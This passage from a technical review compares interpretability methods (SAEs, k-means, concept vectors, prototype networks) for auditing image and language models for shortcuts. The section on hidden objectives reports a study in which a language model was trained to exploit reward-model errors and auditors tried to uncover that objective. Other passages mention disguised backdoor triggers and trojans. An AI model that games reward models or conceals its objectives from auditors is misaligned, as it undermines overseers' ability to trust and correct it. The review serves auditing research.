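Small shared changes matter because shortcuts can consist of them. Suppose heavy JPEG compression shifts one of 128 activation coordinates by 3, every coordinate also varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1, and half the images are compressed. A threshold on the shifted coordinate identifies compressed images with 93% accuracy. A ball around the average compressed activation achieves only about 61%, because distance adds up the random variation in all 128 coordinates.

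Comparing an image's distances to two centers, the average of the compressed images and the average of the uncompressed ones, restores the accuracy to 93% because the irrelevant coordinates cancel. But k-means would find these centers only if compression were one of the largest differences in the data. With photographs of 200 bird species, the centers would more likely correspond to species. An auditor who suspects compression can supply the two averages and find the shortcut with either method.

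None of these methods can separate two concepts that always occur together in the data, such as gulls and water in the earlier example. An SAE could reconstruct the activations perfectly with a single "gull over water" unit, and k-means could assign all the gull photographs to one center. A probe for water would have the same labels as a probe for gulls. The auditor needs photographs that show one without the other, such as ducks on a lake, to learn from any of these methods which one the model relies on.

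## Tests that compare distances with directions

An auditor who can choose between distance-based and direction-based methods needs to know which of them recovers concepts more reliably. Researchers can test this with concepts whose presence they already know, such as the color of an object or the emotion in a comment. A reliable method should:

- detect the concept with few misses and few false alarms
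- find the same concept when someone repeats the training
- keep working on new data, including data from another source
- change the model's behavior as predicted when someone alters the concept in the activations

### Detection and use

Accurately detecting a concept in a model's activations doesn't show that the model uses it. Suppose one coordinate of the activations tracks open water perfectly, but every later layer ignores it. A detector that reads this coordinate would make no mistakes, but changing the coordinate wouldn't change any of the model's labels.

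Even if the model uses the concept, the best detector may be a poor tool for altering it. Suppose half the photographs show a red object, which adds 2 to the first of two coordinates. Each photograph's brightness adds the same amount to both coordinates, and that amount has a standard deviation of 5 across photographs.

| Direction | Photographs classified correctly | Effect of adding (1, −1) or (2, 0) to an activation without red |
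|---|---|---|
| (1, −1), from a trained probe | 100% | Adds red and lowers brightness by 1 |
| (1, 0), from difference in means | 58% | Adds red only |

The probe subtracts the second coordinate because this cancels the brightness. It therefore detects red perfectly, but moving along its direction also darkens the photograph. Difference in means detects red poorly, but moving along its direction changes the red without changing the brightness. Researchers therefore have to test detection and alteration separately.

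### Detecting labeled concepts

Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, compared several kinds of concept vector on photographs and texts in which people had marked the concepts. They computed four kinds themselves:

- A linear separator is a probe trained on examples with and without the concept.
- A mean prototype is the average activation of examples with the concept.
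- A k-means prototype is the center of one of 1,000 clusters. Labels served only to pick the cluster that detected the concept best on validation data.
- A cluster separator is a probe trained to predict membership in a k-means cluster. The researchers again used labels to pick the best one.

K-means uses distance to find its centers, but Goldberg and colleagues used the centers as directions. They scored each token (a piece of text or an image patch) by its dot product with the center. A photograph or text counted as containing the concept if its highest token score exceeded a threshold. The table shows F1 scores for Llama 3.2 Vision, the only one of their three models tested on both photographs and texts.

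| Concepts | Linear separator | Mean prototype | K-means prototype | Cluster separator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (COCO) | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Objects and their parts (Pascal) | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Materials (OpenSurfaces) | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Arguments in essays (PERSUADE) | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Topics in software reviews (El Capitan) | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
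| Emotions in comments (GoEmotions) | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.45 |

Counting the other two models, the linear separator beat both kinds of prototype in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. Its average lead over k-means was 0.04. The separator had an advantage because it learned from labels throughout, while k-means needed them only for the final choice.

Comparing the two cluster-based vectors is fairer because they start from the same clusters and use the same labels. The k-means prototype did better in eight combinations and the cluster separator in four, mostly by small margins, so a trained boundary was no better overall than the cluster center. The separator's lead over the mean prototype may come from its use of counterexamples, since the mean prototype uses only examples that contain the concept.

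K-means prototypes also beat the labeled averages in seven of the 12 combinations. Detection needs only one matching token, so a cluster that represents one common way of mentioning, say, a software update may work better than an average that blends all the ways.

SAEs scored lower than k-means on the photographs. On everyday objects, for example, they reached 0.58, compared with 0.70 for k-means on the image model CLIP. But these results don't establish which method is better, because the SAE covered only one layer of CLIP, while k-means could use the best of six layers for each concept. For text, the SAEs came from a different model.

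The method of combining token scores mattered more than the kind of vector. With Llama's linear separators on everyday objects, using the average token score instead of the highest lowered F1 from 0.83 to 0.67. An auditor comparing published scores could easily mistake such a difference for an advantage of one kind of vector.

Individual token scores were also noisy. In a photograph of a dog reflected in a car mirror, the vectors for "animal" and "person" both highlighted the dog. Even at the best layer for materials, only about 40% of the tokens that showed a material scored above the cutoff for the top 2% of tokens from photographs without it.

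Goldberg and colleagues also ran causal tests. In 80 of 83 cases, removing the attention heads most closely aligned with a concept weakened the concept's strongest signals more than removing random heads did. They also added and removed highlighted tokens and measured how similar the activations remained to a target vector for the concept. Both tests help explain where the concept signal comes from, but neither measures whether the model's answers depend on it.

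### Class averages as classifiers

In *Sparse Prototype Code Underlies Classification and Prediction Across Modalities*, Avidan, Lee and Sompolinsky (2026) tested class averages on 36 pretrained models. The classes were 1,000 kinds of object in photographs, 310 kinds of sound, and 320 words that language models had to predict in children's stories.

They call the averages prototypes, but their classifier scales each average to length 1 and picks the class with the highest dot product, which may not be the class with the nearest average. For an input at (1.5, 0.5), two classes might compare as follows.

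| Class | Average | Squared distance from the input | Dot product with the scaled average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 0) | 6.5 | **1.50** |
| B | (1, 1) | **0.5** | 1.41 |

The input is much closer to B, but the classifier chooses A.

Avidan and colleagues compared this classifier with a trained linear one, fitting both on 90% of the data and testing them on the rest. The trained classifier was more accurate by an average of 4.7 percentage points for photographs, 6.3 for predicting the next word, 8.8 for sounds and 12.1 for filling in a masked word. For the three image models that had learned from class labels, the difference was between −0.5 and 1.6 points. An auditor of such a model would lose little accuracy by using class averages, at least on data similar to the examples that were averaged.

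In one of their experiments, they rotated each class's activations in the image model DINOv3 at random around the class average. Every activation stayed the same distance from its class average, but accuracy rose from 85.5% to 100%. The errors had therefore depended on the direction of the deviations, especially whether they pointed toward the average of a similar class. Distance from a class's own average can't explain the errors by itself. Among 89 classes with nearly the same relative spread, accuracy ranged from 61.8% to 99.6%.

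The reported averages imply that only about 6% of the variance within a DINOv3 class lies along the class's own direction. A test that sets a threshold on the distance to one class average would therefore depend mostly on the other 94%. Comparing the distances to two class averages avoids this problem, as in the earlier example with compressed images.

Each class also had few serious competitors. On average, the strongest competitor in 90% of a class's photographs was one of about 14 other classes. Some of the main competitors look like the class, such as "jaguar" for "leopard". Others tend to appear in the same scene, such as "stage" for "flute" and "plate" for "king crab". A list of these competitors could give an auditor ideas about possible shortcuts, though it doesn't show that the model relies on the stage to recognize a flute.

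### Altering a concept

Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, tested whether concept vectors can change what a model reports about an image. They used three models that answer questions about pictures, and computed three kinds of vector for each of six colors:

- The centroid is the average activation for the color, minus the overall average.
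- The probe vector comes from a linear classifier trained to detect the color.
- The constrained probe keeps only those components of the probe vectors that fit a regular pattern of colors and shapes.

Subtracting the overall average turns the centroid into a direction, much like a difference in means. To change red into blue, the researchers removed each activation's component along the red vector and added one of the same size along the blue vector.

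They then asked the model for the color of the object in 60 real photographs. In a harder test with drawn shapes, the model had to report, for example, a blue triangle instead of a red square, while still reporting a third shape correctly. The table shows how often the change succeeded.

| Test | Vector | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL2.5 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Color in photographs | Probe | 3.7% | 61.1% | 3.7% |
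| | Constrained probe | 32.2% | 92.0% | 16.3% |
| | Centroid | 84.7% | 88.4% | 95.7% |
| Color and shape in drawings | Probe | 0.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| | Constrained probe | 44.2% | 46.8% | 17.9% |
| | Centroid | 78.1% | 35.9% | 75.3% |

The centroids for colors came from simple drawings, so their success on photographs is good evidence that they generalize to new data. The comparison with probes is less conclusive, because each centroid came from pictures of a single shape, while the probes were trained on scenes with several shapes. Some of the centroids' advantage may come from the cleaner single-shape pictures. On InternVL2.5, the constrained probes did better in both tests.

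Savietto and colleagues also used the similarity between centroids to predict mistakes. The models had to say whether a picture of 2 to 40 shapes contained, for instance, a purple heart. Accuracy fell as the cosine between the target's centroid and that of the most similar other shape in the picture increased. The correlation was between −0.90 and −0.97 when the target was present, and between −0.69 and −0.88 when it was absent. The correlations are across groups of pictures with similar cosines, which averages out much of the random variation, so predictions for a single picture would be less reliable.

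*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tests how well methods detect concepts in two Gemma 2 language models and alter the models' output. Difference in means was among the best detectors, and SAEs were not competitive on either task. Asking for the concept in the prompt changed the output more successfully than any method that edits activations. Choosing SAE units with labeled examples instead of machine-written descriptions improved detection considerably, so some of the SAEs' trouble with detection came from relying on those descriptions. Both difference in means and SAEs use directions, so the benchmark doesn't test distances.

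### Curved concepts

The activations for some concepts lie along curves or curved surfaces, called manifolds, rather than along a single direction or in a compact group. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found this for concepts with a natural order, such as ages, temperatures and days of the week, in the language model Llama 3.1 8B. The days of the week formed a ring. When the researchers moved activations gradually from the center for "Wednesday" to the center for "Thursday", the probabilities of the model's answers changed smoothly, which is evidence that the arrangement affects behavior. Savietto and colleagues similarly found that the centroids of 100 hues formed a distorted ring, with the greens close together.

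Both families of methods split a ring into separate concepts, and the auditor has to notice that they belong together. Suppose the seven days of the week lie evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1. A projection can isolate Monday, which scores 1 on its own direction while Sunday and Tuesday score 0.62. K-means with seven centers can isolate it too. The auditor could work out the order of the days from the distances between the centers, because neighboring days are 0.87 apart, days two steps apart 1.56, and days three steps apart 1.95. The angles between the seven directions contain the same information.

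Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE on Llama's activations. On average, the SAEs spread each manifold over many more units than its dimensions require. In the manifold for calendar years, many units responded to years with a particular last digit, while others represented the decade. An auditor who examined one unit at a time might report a concept such as "years ending in 7" and miss the timeline that the units represent together.

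To put such pieces back together, Bhalla and colleagues grouped units by whether activity in one made activity in another more or less likely. This recovered temperature, colors and political bias as separate groups, and revealed an unexpected manifold for how uncertain a scientific measurement is. In a test on nine units from three known concepts, grouping units by how similar their vectors were failed, so joint activity was a better guide than closeness in latent space. But the method groups the units of an SAE, so its success doesn't show that clustering the activations directly would work.

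In *Beyond Linear Concepts*, Specht, Krey and colleagues (2026) cluster the activations directly. They compress the activations to 50 dimensions and treat each dense area as a concept. These areas can be curved or irregular, unlike the regions that k-means produces. But across nine language models, the median share of tokens that belonged to any concept was only 45%, and it fell from about 65% in early layers to 40% in late ones. An auditor who relied on these clusters would have no concept for more than half of the tokens. Specht and colleagues use the clusters to compare models and layers, so their results don't show how accurately a cluster matches a human-labeled concept.

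Clustering also shares a problem that SAEs have with related concepts. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) examined absorption, in which a specific unit suppresses a more general one. For example, the unit for "tennis" may stay inactive on a picture of a tennis racket because the unit for "tennis racket" is active. K-means has this problem by design, because if "tennis racket" has its own center, the activations nearest to it can't also count as "tennis".

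Bhalla and colleagues suggest that curved concepts may also explain why repeated training gives different SAE units. If activations fill a ring evenly and four units cover it, a second run might place its units halfway between the first four. The closest pairs would then have a cosine of only 0.71, although both sets cover the ring equally well. K-means has the same problem, because rotating its centers around an evenly filled ring doesn't change how well they fit. The comparison by Goldberg and colleagues doesn't measure how much the centers vary between runs, because they computed the error ranges of their detection scores by resampling the test examples, not by repeating the clustering.

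### The missing comparison

These studies support conclusions about how to choose a direction. Separators trained with counterexamples were better for detection than averages of positive examples. For alteration, averages usually worked better than probes, although the two were computed from different images. Neither result shows whether distances or directions work better, because every average was used as a direction.

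A direct test would score the same activations by their distance from one center p and by their projection onto it. The earlier formulas imply that the two rankings can differ only because distance also depends on the length of the activation. For p = (1, 0), the activation (3, 0) has a higher projection than p but lies 2 units away from it. Projection gives the better score if (3, 0) is an especially strong example of the concept, and distance does if it represents something else.

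A test that compares distances with directions must preserve the activations' original lengths. Specht and colleagues scale all activations to length 1 before clustering, so on their data the distance and direction scores would rank the activations identically. Hindupur and colleagues came closer to a direct test with SpaDE, but SpaDE and the SAEs they compared it with each learned their own units, so both the centers and the scores differed.

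The test should also use the same layer and labeled examples for both scores. Repeating the clustering from different starting points would measure stability, and testing on data from another source would measure generalization. The concepts should include some that vary in strength, some that lie inside others, and some that curve, because the result may well differ between them.

Testing behavior is harder, because a distance doesn't specify a single change for all inputs. To move an activation x toward p, a researcher adds a fraction of p − x, which is a different vector for every input. If the fraction is 1, every activation becomes identical to p and loses all other information. The researcher would therefore have to use a smaller fraction and check that the model's answers about other properties stay the same.

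## Audits of models with known faults

Because an auditor's task is to find faults, the most direct way to judge an explanation method for auditing is to try it on models whose faults are already known. Researchers can count how often the method reveals a planted shortcut (hits), how often it doesn't (misses), and how often it points to a shortcut in a clean model (false alarms). Nicolson (2024), in *Towards useful interpretability for medical imaging*, calls it complex or even impossible to measure how well a method explains a model, and proposes measuring how useful it is to a particular kind of user for a particular task.

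Suppose 20 of 100 models rely on a shortcut, and two methods give these results:

| Method | Faulty models flagged | Clean models flagged | Flagged models that are faulty | Unflagged models that are clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 of 20 | 24 of 80 | 43% | 97% |
| B | 8 of 20 | 0 of 80 | 100% | 87% |

Method B is better for showing that a model has a fault, and method A is better for ruling one out. The auditor must spend time checking each of A's false alarms on edited images. B's misses are more dangerous, because nothing prompts the auditor to check those models.

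It also matters whether the tester knew what to look for. An auditor who suspects a particular fault may not need an explanation, because editing an image can show whether the model has it. But an auditor looking for unknown faults needs something that suggests where to look. Many experiments with known faults test only whether an auditor can confirm a fault they already suspect.

### Colored patches on skin photographs

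In *Interpreting and Correcting Medical Image Classification with PIP-Net*, Nauta, Hegeman and colleagues (2023) trained PIP-Net to separate malignant from benign skin lesions. Half of the benign photographs in their dataset contain colored patches (color calibration charts), while none of the malignant ones do. They chose the dataset because they already knew about this problem, and they had masks that marked the patches. They counted a prototype as patch-related if at least 20% of the image regions where it was found overlapped a patch, and 43 prototypes met this threshold.

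To check that the network relied on the patches, researchers pasted patches into photographs of malignant lesions. They then set the weights of all patch-related prototypes to zero and repeated the test.

| Test photographs | Accuracy of original network | Accuracy without patch prototypes |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant | 67.0% | 69.3% |
| Malignant, patch pasted in | 9.1% | 65.7% |
| Benign, with patch | 100.0% | 99.9% |
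| Full test set | 94.1% | 93.5% |

Pasting patches onto the 361 malignant photographs made the original network miss about 209 more cancers. Without its patch prototypes, the network missed only about 13 more. It may have missed these because some of the remaining prototypes still respond to patches, or because the pasted patches cover useful parts of the image.

The audit clearly succeeded, but only in finding a fault that the testers already suspected. Pasting patches into images would have exposed the same shortcut in a classifier without prototypes. The prototypes were more useful for the repair, because they identified which weights to remove, and the network needed no retraining. Nauta and colleagues suggest that people could have found the patch prototypes by eye, since only 119 prototypes affected the result, but they used the masks to find them.

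### A shortcut found by inspection

The same researchers trained PIP-Net to detect hip fractures in X-rays from a Dutch hospital. Nobody had planted a fault, but the researchers found a shortcut by looking through the network's prototypes. They already knew that an earlier hip-fracture model had relied on patient and hospital variables. Of the 42 prototypes that counted toward "fracture", 20 appeared only in one type of view, which the hospital takes in the emergency room when a patient cannot move. Immobile patients often have a broken hip, so the view predicts the label.

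When the researchers disabled these 20 prototypes, the network gave a score of zero to about half of the images with that view. They conclude that the network had classified some of those images by the view alone. But a prototype that appears only in one view may detect either the view or a fracture as it looks from that angle, and disabling the prototype removes that evidence in either case. A stronger test would count how often the network predicts a fracture in images of unbroken hips in the same view.

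Even so, this is the best evidence among the prototype studies that inspecting prototypes can help uncover a fault nobody had specified. It doesn't show how many faults the inspection missed, because no complete list exists. For example, some ankle prototypes focused on soft tissue with no apparent medical relevance, and the researchers did not determine what information the tissue held.

Inspecting the prototypes also turned up problems in the data. One prototype matched casts and splints, which showed that the ankle dataset included follow-up X-rays that should have been excluded. Another matched text in the corner of a few hip X-rays. PIP-Net had learned the text prototype during pretraining, before it used any labels, so the prototype's existence is not evidence that the classifier relied on text.

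Prototypes can also miss a planted fault. Baniecki and Biecek trained PIP-Nets to change their prediction in response to a small visual trigger. In the plain version of the attack, a prototype could highlight the trigger, but a disguised version kept the trigger out of the explanation.

PIP-Net may also be hard to train for some tasks. *MedicalPatchNet* (2025) reports that PIP-Net produced meaningful predictions for only two of 14 chest X-ray labels. The other 12 scored zero on every measure, including sensitivity and specificity. Taken literally, zero on both would mean that every prediction for those labels was wrong, so the result looks more like a failed run than a measurement of PIP-Net's limits.

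### Marking prototypes and retraining

Setting a weight to zero doesn't stop a network from learning the same shortcut again. Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues developed ProtoPDebug to prevent this in *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks* (2022). A person looks at each ProtoPNet prototype alongside the training images that match it best, and marks any match that shows a shortcut. The software cuts out the marked region and adds it to a list of forbidden examples. The person can also mark good matches for the network to keep.

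The network then trains further with two additional loss terms. The forgetting term is the highest score that any of a class's prototypes gives to a forbidden example, averaged over the classes. Lowering it moves the prototypes away from the confound. The remembering term moves them toward the good examples. The process repeats until the person finds no more confounds.

The researchers tested ProtoPDebug on three kinds of fault, and knew a different amount about each.

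**Planted squares.** To test ProtoPDebug, researchers added colored squares to the training photographs of three out of five bird species, with a different color for each species. The test photographs had no squares. After the researchers gave ProtoPDebug one example of each square to forbid, it performed as well as a ProtoPNet trained on clean photographs. A rival method, in which people mark the relevant pixels in each image, didn't reach that level even with every training image marked. The experiment tests only the repair, because the researchers supplied the faults. ProtoPDebug still occasionally learned a prototype for water, which was not on the forbidden list.

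**Natural backgrounds.** The researchers chose five bird species whose backgrounds had an especially large effect on performance. They knew that the background was a problem, but not which part of it. The first prototypes included branches and sky. When they forbade the branches for one species, the network learned a prototype for a chain instead. After two rounds of correction, all prototypes looked acceptable, and the average F1 score on test photographs had risen from 0.56 to 0.62.

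**COVID-19 X-rays.** An earlier study had shown that classifiers trained on this data relied on annotations and on traces of how the images were made. Correcting the prototypes raised the F1 score from 0.26 to 0.54 on X-rays from other collections. Because the test images came from different sources, this is good evidence that the marked prototypes had been harmful. However, the corrected network was still poor if the score refers to the COVID class, since labeling every test image "COVID" would give 0.51.

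The chain shows why an auditor should inspect a model again after each repair. But even repeated inspection finds only confounds that people can see. If a network relied on JPEG compression, its prototypes could still show only birds' heads, and the auditor would stop without removing the shortcut.

### Prototypes on the background of faces

In *Diverse by Design*, Lin and Wright (2026) trained ProtoPNet on video frames to detect manipulated faces. They describe ten of the network's 50 prototypes, eight on the background and two on the cheeks. Nobody had planted a fault, and they did not start from a known one, but they had outlines of the faces that showed where they expected the network to look.

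They attribute the pattern to severe background bias, which in their view keeps the network from learning the relevant features. But ProtoPNet was 93.2% accurate, and the versions of their own network, whose prototypes covered more of the face, were 93.2% to 93.8% accurate. The background may have predicted the label in this dataset, which would make it a shortcut. The scores may also have depended on the face even though the highlighted regions were elsewhere, since a ProtoPNet cell can respond to distant pixels. Swapping the backgrounds of real and manipulated faces would distinguish the two explanations, but they report no such test. The result therefore gives reason to suspect a fault but doesn't confirm one.

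One version of their network penalizes prototypes for activating on the background and uses only patches that are mostly foreground during projection. An auditor should be careful with this kind of repair, because it ensures that the displayed patches show faces, but the scores may still depend on other parts of the image.

### Signals that nobody mentioned

The study by Adebayo and colleagues is one of the few that separate known from unknown faults and count false alarms. They planted three signals (a hospital tag, stripes and a blurred background) in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. To verify the fault, they added the signal to images that the model had assigned to other classes. They counted a model as faulty if this changed more than 85% of its answers to the class linked to the signal, and as clean if none of the three signals changed more than 10%.

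They then compared explanations from the faulty and clean models. For hand X-rays containing a tag, the faulty model's heatmaps had a similarity of 0.65 to 0.81 to the correct explanation for that model, which highlights only the tag (1 means identical). The clean model's heatmaps scored 0.46 to 0.61 against the same tag-only heatmap, even though that model ignored the tag. An auditor who saw the tag highlighted could easily report a fault that didn't exist.

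A heatmap can't highlight a tag in an image that doesn't contain one. Three of the four heatmap methods still gave noticeably different results for the faulty and clean models on such images. But an auditor usually has no clean copy of the model to compare against, and the difference wouldn't show that a tag was the cause.

Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) checks how each concept on a list affects a class score. When the planted signal was on the list, TCAV revealed the tag and the stripes but did not reliably reveal the blur. When the signal was not on the list, results for the other concepts did not differ significantly between faulty and clean models. TCAV produced fewer false alarms than the heatmaps.

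In a user study, 200 people rated whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine-learning model. Only some participants had been told about possible spurious signals. The table shows the median ratings.

| Explanation | Clean model, not told | Clean model, told | Faulty model, not told | Faulty model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
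| Heatmap (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who used TCAV and had been told about the signals rejected the faulty model. Without that hint, heatmaps and TCAV made people more doubtful but did not lead them to reject it. People shown influential training examples gave clean and faulty models the same median rating. Like prototypes, these examples come from the training data, but they are whole images ranked by their estimated effect on the model's prediction. The result is therefore a reason for caution about showing examples, but it does not test prototype networks.

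*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and argues that some explanations computed after training may effectively detect unknown spurious correlations. It also proposes a way to compare all types of explanation on this task.

### Concepts described in words

A list of concepts is less of a limitation if adding to it is easy. *TextCAVs* (Nicolson, Gal and Noble, 2024) creates concept vectors from text instead of example images. It uses a separate model that represents images and text in a shared latent space, and trains a linear map from that space to the latent space of the model under examination. Any sentence can then be converted into a direction in the examined model's latent space. The dot product of this direction with the gradient of a class score measures how much the score would rise if the activations moved slightly in that direction. At the last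 layer before the class scores, the gradient is the same for every image, so the test needs only the sentence and the model's weights.

The researchers planted a bias in a chest X-ray model that detects atelectasis, a collapsed lung. They removed every atelectasis patient without a support device, such as a tube or pacemaker, from the training data, so all the remaining atelectasis patients had one. They then ranked 5,000 sentences from radiology reports by their effect on the atelectasis score and examined the top 50.

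| | Standard model | Biased model |
|---|---|---|
| Top sentences about atelectasis | 28 of 50 | 2 of 50 |
| Top sentences about support devices | 13 of 50 | 44 of 50 |
| Area under the ROC curve, standard test set | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Area under the ROC curve, biased test set | not reported | 0.81 |

The method revealed the bias clearly, and someone unaware of the bias would probably have noticed 44 sentences about devices. The study did not test this, since the researchers had planted the bias and labeled the sentences themselves. The 13 device sentences for the standard model are harder to interpret. That model may also use devices to some extent, or the translation from text to activations may be inaccurate. An auditor who saw only those 13 sentences would need another test to tell which.

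The same method came third in a competition to find trojans, which are faults planted in image classifiers so that a particular trigger changes the output. It also helped identify all four of the competition's secret trojans. The testers didn't know what the fault in each model was, but they knew there was one, which made it easier to find. The method still depends on someone including the right words, and radiology reports, for example, often mention tubes but are unlikely to mention file compression.

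Concept vectors can also mislead an auditor who tests for the right concept. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, describe three reasons:

- A vector for "striped" may also represent "red" if the model associates the two. A test for stripes then includes the effect of redness.
- A vector in one layer may have no counterpart with the same effect in another layer, so the result can depend on which layer the auditor chooses.
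- If the stripes in the example images are always on the left, the vector may represent "stripes on the left" instead of stripes in general.

In a study of a melanoma classifier, overlap between concepts made some results uninterpretable, and the choice of negative examples could substantially change what a concept vector meant. The researchers recommend testing several layers, checking how related concepts overlap, and mapping where in the image each vector responds. An auditor who skips these checks risks both false alarms and missed faults.

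### When the displayed concepts are not the reason

Concept bottleneck models predict named attributes first and the class second, which avoids the search for concepts. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (October 2026) tests whether the displayed attribute scores account for the species prediction. The researchers didn't plant a fault, but they looked for two specific weaknesses: a model may use information that the scores don't express, and a score may not depend on the attribute it is named after.

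The first weakness was in concept embedding models, a variant that passes a vector for each attribute to the final layer. One such model identified 76.9% of the test birds correctly. A linear classifier reached 69.7% when given only the displayed attribute scores and 75.0% when given the hidden vectors. The vectors therefore contained some of the information behind the predictions that the displayed scores lacked.

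To test for the second weakness, they blurred the body part that an attribute describes. The attribute's score, which ranges from 0 to 1, fell by an average of 0.034, which was 0.017 more than when they blurred a random area. Yet the predicted species changed in 19.4% of cases. An auditor who compared the explanations before and after blurring would often see almost the same attributes next to a different species. Naming each concept makes an explanation easier to read, but the auditor still has to check that the score responds to the named feature.

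### Searching for a hidden objective

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested discovery more directly in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a language model to exploit errors in reward models, which are programs that score a model's answers during training. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three found it, using methods that included SAEs, attempts to provoke revealing behavior and searches of the training data. The fourth, which could only prompt the model, did not find it.

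The three successful teams had access to both the model's internals and its training data, so this result doesn't show how much the SAEs contributed. The data contained documents describing the reward-model errors, so a text search could uncover important evidence without analyzing activations. To separate the two contributions, an experiment would have to give the SAEs and the training data to different teams. The teams' success is good evidence that audits with extensive access can discover a hidden fault, but weaker evidence that directions work as an auditing method.

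### Showing a fault and ruling one out

Prototypes and directions have both revealed real or planted faults. An advantage of prototypes is that an auditor can look through them without a list of suspected faults, as with the emergency-room view in the hip X-rays. Concept vectors, unlike SAEs, need such a list, although text descriptions make it easy to test thousands of candidates. There is better evidence for using concept vectors to confirm a suspected fault, because Adebayo and colleagues compared faulty models with clean ones. None of the prototype studies above measured how often clean models appear faulty.

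Neither family of explanations has been shown to rule out a fault. Prototypes did not reveal the disguised trigger, and TCAV had trouble detecting the blurred background even when testers looked for it. Adebayo and colleagues used edited images, not explanations, to confirm that their clean models were clean. That check covered only the three signals they had planted, and an auditor who edits images can likewise test only for the signals they choose to edit.

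None of these studies tested prototypes and directions on the same planted fault. Their results are hard to compare because the faults ranged in visibility from bright patches to a slight blur. A fair comparison could plant one shortcut in a prototype network, since an auditor can also look for directions in the activations of its backbone. Both methods would then explain the same decisions, and auditors could search for the shortcut with one or the other.
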